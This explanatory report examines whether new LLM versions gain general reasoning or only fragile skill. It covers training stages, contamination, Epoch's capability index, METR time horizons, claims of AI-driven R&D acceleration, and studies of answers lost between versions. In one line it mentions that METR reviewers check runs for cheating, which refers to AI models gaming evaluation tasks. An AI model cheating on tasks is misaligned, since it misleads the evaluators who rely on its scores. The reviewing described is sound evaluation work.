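# Do successive large language models gain general reasoning, or only incremental and fragile skill?

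## What the question asks, and how a new model version is made

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) release new versions several times a year. A version is any released model or dated snapshot that follows an earlier one from the same developer. A new version usually has a higher average score than the previous one on tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge.

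Some researchers think the rising scores show that each release is better at reasoning in general. Others think each release has only become better at what its developer trained it for, and still fails on tasks nobody thought to check. To judge between these views, it helps to know what developers change when they make a new version, because some changes could plausibly add to general ability and others could not.

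### How developers make a version

An LLM is built around a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that training runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Nobody writes rules of grammar or algebra into the network. Most current models share one design, the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the text that matter most for the next calculation.

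The first and longest stage is pre-training. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each point. If it gave the true next token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over trillions of tokens. The text includes proofs, computer programs and arguments, and a model that captures some of the regularities behind them will predict them better than one that has only stored common phrases. Much of the disagreement is about how far pre-training captures these regularities.

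Large companies publish little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published everything about its Olmo 3 models, including the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the following figures for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights.

| Stage | Training material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text | about 45 days |
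| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens of selected text, mathematics and coding problems, instructions and worked reasoning | 1.5 days |
| Long-document training | 100 billion tokens of long documents and mid-training data | 1 day |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Requests with long worked answers | 2 days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days |
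| Reinforcement learning | Problems to attempt, many with checkable answers | 5 days |

The last three rows are post-training. A model fresh from pre-training only continues text, so people who used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, had to write prompts full of examples for it to continue. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In preference tuning, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) places the change from text-completer to chat assistant at GPT-3.5. The research behind GPT-3.5 had found that tuning on human feedback made models follow users' intentions better and produce fewer untruths than plain GPT-3. Preference tuning rewards what raters like, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*,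 a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that it can amplify raters' biases.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs no rater. The model makes several attempts at a task, such as a competition mathematics problem or a coding exercise, and a program compares each final answer with a key or runs the code against a set of tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. Nobody has to write worked solutions, so a developer can continue for as long as there are problems of suitable difficulty. The method is limited because most human work has no answer key. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning to open-ended chat, where the reward has to come from some judgment of quality.

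Training of this kind is central to today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so writing more steps means more computation on the question. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 can set how much of this reasoning the model does. Afridi and colleagues use "reasoning model" as a name for that feature and take no position on whether the machine thinks, which seems sensible.

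### What changes between versions, and what changes silently

Earlier gains came largely from bigger networks and more pre-training. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Olmo 3.1 is an extreme case, because it uses the same pre-trained model as Olmo 3. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra training took about 4,700 chip-days, compared with roughly 40,700 for the main pre-training phase.

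The pre-trained Olmo 3 model scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 31.0% for OLMo 2, the previous generation. The gap was far larger after post-training, when OLMo 2's assistant scored 49.2% and Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning model, scored 96.2%. Some of that 47-point gap comes from working at length before answering, which OLMo 2 did not do, but these scores don't show how much comes from that and how much from better training.

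Other changes are harder to see from outside. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system of two models, one fast and one that reasons for longer, with a router that decides which of them receives a request. Two questions typed into the same product on the same day may go to different models. Afridi and colleagues conclude that routing, access to tools, safety tuning and the interface have become part of what people call "the model". They also find that public documentation has thinned as the products have spread. OpenAI documented GPT-3 and GPT-4 in research-style reports, but later models in product pages, release notes and safety documents. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a score moved because the developer changed the mix of training data or the router's rules.

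Progress also depends on the software around the model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use, and agent scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Todd says all four were still working in October 2026. But a gain from better scaffolding may not change the ability of the network itself.

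### Benchmarks and contamination

Most of the evidence about model versions comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the problems of a mathematics competition with one point for each correct final answer. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can give two versions the same test. But a fixed test also tends to end up on the internet, and developers train models on internet data, so a model may have trained on the tasks used to test it.

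Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may measure recall rather than problem-solving. Ettinger and colleagues point to an odd symptom: when a model's mid-training data include the test, reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness can raise the score as much as rewards for correct answers do. Presumably, this is because training only has to bring out what the network has already stored. Outsiders can seldom check for contamination, since few developers release their training data.

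The Olmo team set aside four benchmarks and did not run the pre-trained model on them until release, so that no decision during development could favour them. Olmo 3 still beat OLMo 2 on all four, by 3 to 14 percentage points. This precaution rules out tuning to those particular tests, but not to their subjects, which were coding, mathematics, mixed reasoning and academic knowledge. The team had chosen its data to strengthen most of these.

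Even a clean test score can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also calls current abilities "jagged" because the same system does well on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks.

### Four claims that evidence can test

"The new version reasons better" runs together at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

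1. Average scores rise from one version to the next.
2. Little is lost on the way: the new version still does what the old one could do.
3. Success is repeatable, and it survives rewording and other small changes to the task.
4. The gains reach tasks for which the developer did not train the model.

A rising average settles only the claim about averages. Suppose an old version answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 80. The successor may have kept all 70 and added ten, or it may have added 30 and lost 20. Olmo is a mild real example. Between the OLMo 2 assistant and Olmo 3.1 Think, scores rose on fifteen of the sixteen benchmarks in Ettinger and colleagues' main comparison, but fell from 37.2% to 30.9% on PopQA, a test of factual recall.

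An average score also doesn't show how repeatable a model's results are. A model that scores 80% may solve the same four fifths of the tasks every time, or it may solve each task four times out of five. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding which jobs to hand over to the model.

People use four words loosely in this debate, so this report defines them. Gains are convergent when different abilities improve together. The average rises, little existing ability is lost, tasks outside the training also improve, and weak areas catch up with strong ones. Gains are incremental when the average rises but the improvement stays close to what the developer trained for. A model is reliable when it succeeds repeatedly, even under rewording and small disturbances, and gives some signal when it is likely to fail. Its skill is fragile when it succeeds on the standard form of a task but fails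 on a second attempt or after a trivial change.

Song and colleagues define fragility similarly. They distinguish plain failure, whether across many tasks or within one domain, from performance that looks adequate but is unstable under minor variations. One example in their survey comes from tests of whether a model can track another person's mistaken belief. GPT-3 largely failed these tests. GPT-4o and o1-mini, OpenAI models from 2024, solved many of the standard tests but still made errors after simple changes. Those two models are more than two years old, so the example illustrates a pattern but is weak evidence about current versions.

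Breadth and reliability are separate. A chess program is reliable but narrow. A model could improve at every task together and still be fragile at all of them, in which case its gains would be convergent but of little use to a hospital, which needs reliability.

"Convergence" can also mean that different developers' models become alike. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) recalls warning in 2023 that OpenAI would not keep its lead because every company was following the same path, with very similar techniques and datasets. He may well be right about that, but it is not evidence for or against general ability, since similar models may share a broad competence or may share the same gaps because they had the same training data.

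### The two positions

Marcus is also the best-known sceptic, holding that scaling up LLMs yields fluent but unreliable pattern matching. On 13 November 2026 he repeated his long-standing warning that they lack reliability, but allowed that there is an argument that things are improving. Nine days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed general intelligence. He wrote that a gifted mathematician had guided the work over months and that it relied on Lean, software that checks every step of a proof and has few equivalents in other fields.

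Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of Google DeepMind's founders, expect the gains to add up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They set this out in September 2026 in the DeepMind Institute's launch essay, which they wrote with James Manyika of Google. The three concede that present systems cannot yet do certain simple things, but they "expect those gaps to be closed soon" (quoted in Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026). When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the AGI era open after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Legg replied that this was premature and that, in his view, the model did not meet even OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). In October Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, Kanchwala reported in *'It's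 Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

Optimists have so far predicted the speed of progress more accurately. Todd compared predictions with the actual progress of the previous 18 months and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Marcus accepts the proof, and Legg and Hassabis accept the basic failures. Their main disagreement is about whether more versions, made in much the same way, will remove those failures. If models worked dependably in fields where no program can check the answer, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's view. If the same basic failures remained several versions from now, Legg and Hassabis's position would be harder to defend than his.

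## How gains across versions are put on one scale

Giving two versions the same test shows which scores higher, but this stops working over several years. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers call it saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

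Some benchmarks saturate within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. The best models could hardly win in the spring of 2026, but by October they were winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A later model could be far better at mathematics than Astra and still gain at most two points there.

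Researchers respond with harder tests, on which scores start low again. Astra wins 98% of Slay the Spire runs at base difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting, so a percentage means little without the difficulty of the test. A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes two results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Astra scored 63% on these puzzles in one set-up and 99% through a new adapter.

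A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no test on which both score in the middle range. But each shares tests with models released in between, which can link the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for doing this, which Epoch uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which sets out the current version, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

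expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point.

Two of Epoch's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. For a model with an ECI of 150, the ARC-AGI exponent is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. The same model should score 59% on WeirdML. The table repeats the calculation for ECIs of 169 and 174 and adds a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.21.

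| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Imaginary harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 1.5% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% | 45% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% | 70% |

The last two rows differ by five ECI points. That difference corresponds to 25 percentage points on the harder benchmark but half a point on ARC-AGI, so raw gains on different tests can't simply be added up.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that make the observed scores likely. A benchmark is rated as difficult if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it, and a model is rated as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. To be included in the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

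The formula depends only on the product α(C − D), so its predictions stay the same if every capability C and difficulty D rises by ten, or if they all double and every slope α halves. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, and does so by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 174 does not mean 16% more ability than a score of 150. Epoch AI says that single values are meaningless and that only comparisons between models are informative.

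On 4 November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) changed how Epoch estimates these values. Epoch now estimates a probability distribution for each model's capability and publishes the mean of that distribution as the model's score. It assumes that observed scores scatter around the expected score, most widely when the expected score is 50% and less as it approaches 0% or 100%. If the typical scatter on a benchmark is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is about 2 points at 99%.

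One advantage is that Epoch can now give the probability that one model is more capable than another, meaning higher on this index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces 100% with 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of replacement affects ECI scores. This is unsurprising given the shape of the curve. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to 44 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the problem should grow as models reach 100% on more benchmarks.

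### The trend since 2023

Epoch AI tracks the frontier, the highest ECI that any model has reached so far. Using data from 1 September 2026, it fitted one straight line to the record-setting models that came before reasoning models and another to the record-setting reasoning models, which start in September 2024. The frontier rose by about 6 points a year in the first group and 14 in the second. The table shows this change in OpenAI's models, using only scores from that edition of the index.

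| OpenAI model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |

Neighbouring versions often have overlapping intervals, so the index is weak evidence about any single small step. It is stronger evidence about the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty halfway between the two models, the expected score would go from about 2% to about 98%.

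The frontier line leaves out any version that does not set a record. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot scored 121.9, about four points below the March original. The intervals overlap, so the decline may not be real, but even a real decline would not appear in the trend.

Scores from different dates should also be compared with care, because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, and a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. By 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart, the scores were 169 and 166. Routine refitting most likely explains the change, since the switch to the Bayesian method came twelve days later. That switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and Astra's score was still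 169 afterwards.

Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. It led Astra by five points, a fair comparison because both scores come from the revised index. About a week later, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. Epoch's 17 November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found them roughly tied.

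Bogaart and colleagues say Fable 5.2 was ahead of the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models, but add that it is "just one data point". The trend fitted to the September data projected a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's score comes from a later edition, so its exact position in that range means little.

### METR's time horizon

An ECI score has no everyday meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts.

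METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human time for most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The AI model then gets six runs at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve relating success to human time:

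chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The formula resembles Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, but METR measures difficulty mainly by timing people, while Epoch infers it from the scores of other AI models.

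A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't imply even odds of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, and its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

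A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR wants tasks that can't be split up this way, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes another fault.

Time horizons also have a saturation problem. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks but found that the newest models could already do most of them. The change also shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

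A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it could only guess how long a human would take. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November METR published results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026.

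An increase from one hour to 27 hours is a little under five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 17 months, and the two measurements were 20 months apart. The agreement is reasonable, considering that METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

### How far to trust the hours

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

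If every human time were double the true value, every model's horizon would also be doubled, and the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. The ratio would change only if the error varied with task length. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

METR warns against applying its time horizons to other kinds of work. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and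 much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

The November tasks included some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these results show only that models lag on such tasks.

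Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because they depend on converting ECI scores into hours and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's. They are still a good reason not to tell an employer that an AI model can do 27 hours of an employee's work.

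### What the two measures have in common

When Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is not far from METR's estimate. Linear growth on the ECI can therefore describe the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score, and developers use the same kind of task in reinforcement learning. Epoch acknowledges that developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case the index would overestimate their models. Still, average performance on demanding, checkable tasks has risen greatly since 2023, and the gains are too large and have lasted too long for measurement error to explain them.

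The ECI is poorly suited to showing whether those gains are general, because its formula gives each model a single capability value. If a new version becomes better at mathematics and worse at law, that pattern appears in Epoch's fit only as scatter around the expected scores. Two versions can therefore have the same ECI and quite different abilities. A time horizon also combines many tasks and doesn't show which ones a new version has gained or lost.

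### Steady or accelerating progress

Several people now argue that progress has sped up again because AI models help to build their successors. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concludes that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

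The speed-up at Anthropic appears in public scores. In Epoch's September data, Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a rate of about 22 points a year. But nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts, argued in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. On this account, Anthropic got the same benefit a year later from large-scale reinforcement learning, and AI research assistants need not have contributed much.

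Google DeepMind's experience also counts against a general acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says the company reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The company's position has since become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

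The steady progress that DeepMind reports is still fast. If DeepMind's index resembles Epoch's, steady progress is also compatible with time horizons that keep doubling. The next few Anthropic releases should help settle the argument about acceleration. Anthropic's scores will keep rising at roughly their new rate if nostalgebraist is right, whereas the rate should keep increasing as AI assistants improve if their help is the main cause.

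## What gets worse when one version replaces another

Neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon shows which abilities a new version has lost. To find out, researchers give the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one.

### Counting gains and losses

A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. The reverse is a positive flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed judging updates by their rate of negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They worked on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, and gave the example of photo software whose new version mislabels pictures that the old one labelled correctly. Each new mistake feels like a step backward to the owner of the photos, even if there are fewer errors overall.

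Suppose an old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and its successor answers 840, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

There are 90 positive flips and 50 negative flips. The 750 questions that both versions got right count towards both accuracies, so they cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. With N questions,

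change in accuracy = (positive flips / N) − (negative flips / N) = 9% − 5% = 4 points

With only the two accuracies to go on, the losses could be anything from 0 to 160 questions.

Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide by all the questions, which gives 50/1,000, or 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the questions the old version got right, which gives 50/800, or 6.25%. The second definition is closer to what a user wants to know, which is how likely the new version is to fail at something that used to work.

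The two rates can differ greatly when the old version is weak. Sheng and Lu tested an update of Mistral, a small open model, on MATH, the set of 5,000 competition problems. The new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, which is 55% by their definition but about 5% of the whole set. Anyone quoting a negative flip rate should therefore give the definition too.

### What an unchanged model would lose

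A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If its chance of success on a question is p, the chance that it succeeds on the first run and fails on the second is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 25%, when p is one half. If the old version in the example had a 50% chance of success on each of 200 of the 1,000 questions, running it twice would produce about 50 negative flips and 50 positive flips on those questions. The 50 losses in the table might therefore be due to chance rather than the update. Researchers need to run an unchanged model twice to find out how many flips to expect from chance.

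Retraining causes flips too. Yan and colleagues compared two image models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet their results differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If the differences split evenly, replacing one model with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no improvement in accuracy.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, dealt with run-to-run variation by asking every question ten times. He tested two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli borrowed a statistic that researchers in clinical psychology use to decide whether a patient has really changed. It divides the change in a question's success rate by the uncertainty in that change, and the change counts as real if the ratio is above 1.96 or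 below −1.96.

For the Qwen pair, accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The newer version did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. On half of these questions, the number of correct answers in ten runs changed by at least nine, which would almost never happen between two sets of ten runs of the same model. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that this could produce at least 254 losses. But that check seems to test only whether losses outnumber gains, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the losses.

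A single run can mislead, as the Llama pair shows. Comparing one answer from each version flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those changes were within the noise. The two families also got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 was worse at physics despite its higher average, and Qwen got worse at law.

### How much real updates lose

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of negative flips in language models. Companies that build products on open models often train a small add-on, called an adapter, for their own task, and must retrain it when the underlying model changes. To study these updates, the team trained adapters for four tasks, using the same method on old and new versions of small Llama, Vicuna and Phi models.

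The highest reported rate of negative flips, more than 60%, almost certainly comes from summarising dialogues. In that task, the new version's summary counted as a negative flip if it shared even slightly fewer words with a human-written summary than the old version's did. Two equally good models would each score lower than the other about half the time, so we would expect a rate near 50% even if quality had not changed. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the rate was 49% and the average score barely changed.

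In the main comparisons on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, between 2% and 12% of all questions went from right to wrong. This share was generally highest where the average gain was small. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%, while 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong. When Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 69.8%, and only 2.5% of the questions went from right to wrong, partly because Phi 1 had fewer right answers to lose. Some of Llama's losses would probably also have appeared if the team had trained the adapter twice on the same model, as happened with Yan and colleagues' image models.

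Sheng and Lu studied five later updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that the models answered immediately, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems for which they wrote out their working. "Lost" is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy, points | MMLU-Pro, lost | GSM8K accuracy, points | GSM8K, lost |
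|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |

The updates lost between 24.7% and 29.3% of the old version's right answers on MMLU-Pro, but the old version had been unsure of many of them. In random pairs of one lost and one kept answer, it had been less confident of the lost one between 74% and 84% of the time. On GSM8K, four of the five updates could still solve more than 90% of the problems the old version could solve. So these models mostly kept their solid skills, with Mistral as a clear exception. None of them used a reasoning mode, and all are far weaker than today's best models.

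*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested newer commercial models on a narrower task, grading from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. Search engine developers need these grades and increasingly get them from language models instead of paying people. The study kept the prompts fixed, changed only the model version, and counted a grade as correct if it exactly matched a human's.

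When the models were prompted directly for a grade, accuracy fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 mini on one set of queries, and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. On 28% of all items, the old version was right and the new one was wrong. Those items make up nearly half of the ones the old version graded correctly.

Even so, GPT-5 mini was probably not much worse than its predecessor at recognising relevant passages. The correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the first set and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the second. A general shift towards higher or lower grades doesn't affect correlation, so the new version ranked the passages nearly as well and seems mainly to have used the scale differently. Under a second prompt, which breaks the judgment into a list of questions, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than its predecessor on both sets.

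Fewer answers get worse when the update is smaller. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, released within a few months of each other in 2026, only 2.3% of items went from right to wrong under the direct prompt. But accuracy didn't rise with every version. On the first set of queries, it peaked at 48.3% with version 3.6 and was 46.7% with version 3.8.

To find out what went wrong in the Gemini Flash updates, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new versions' reasoning on the lost items. Under the direct prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31% of cases). Under the list of questions, a third of the losses came from a stricter threshold for calling a passage relevant at all. In another 18%, the new version reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. The model that classified these faults belongs to the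 same family as the versions it compared, although the researchers checked a sample of 50 by hand.

### Preventing and predicting losses

Developers can reduce negative flips through training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on pictures that the old model had labelled correctly. When they retrained an image model this way, the negative flip rate fell from 6.4% to 2.4% while the error rate stayed at about 30%, so most of the negative flips could be avoided without making the model less accurate overall.

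Echterhoff and colleagues use a similar remedy for language models. They take the new version's adapter and train it further, pulling its probabilities towards the old version's wherever it predicts the wrong next token and towards the new version's wherever it predicts the right one. For the Llama 1 to Llama 2 update, this reduced negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions.

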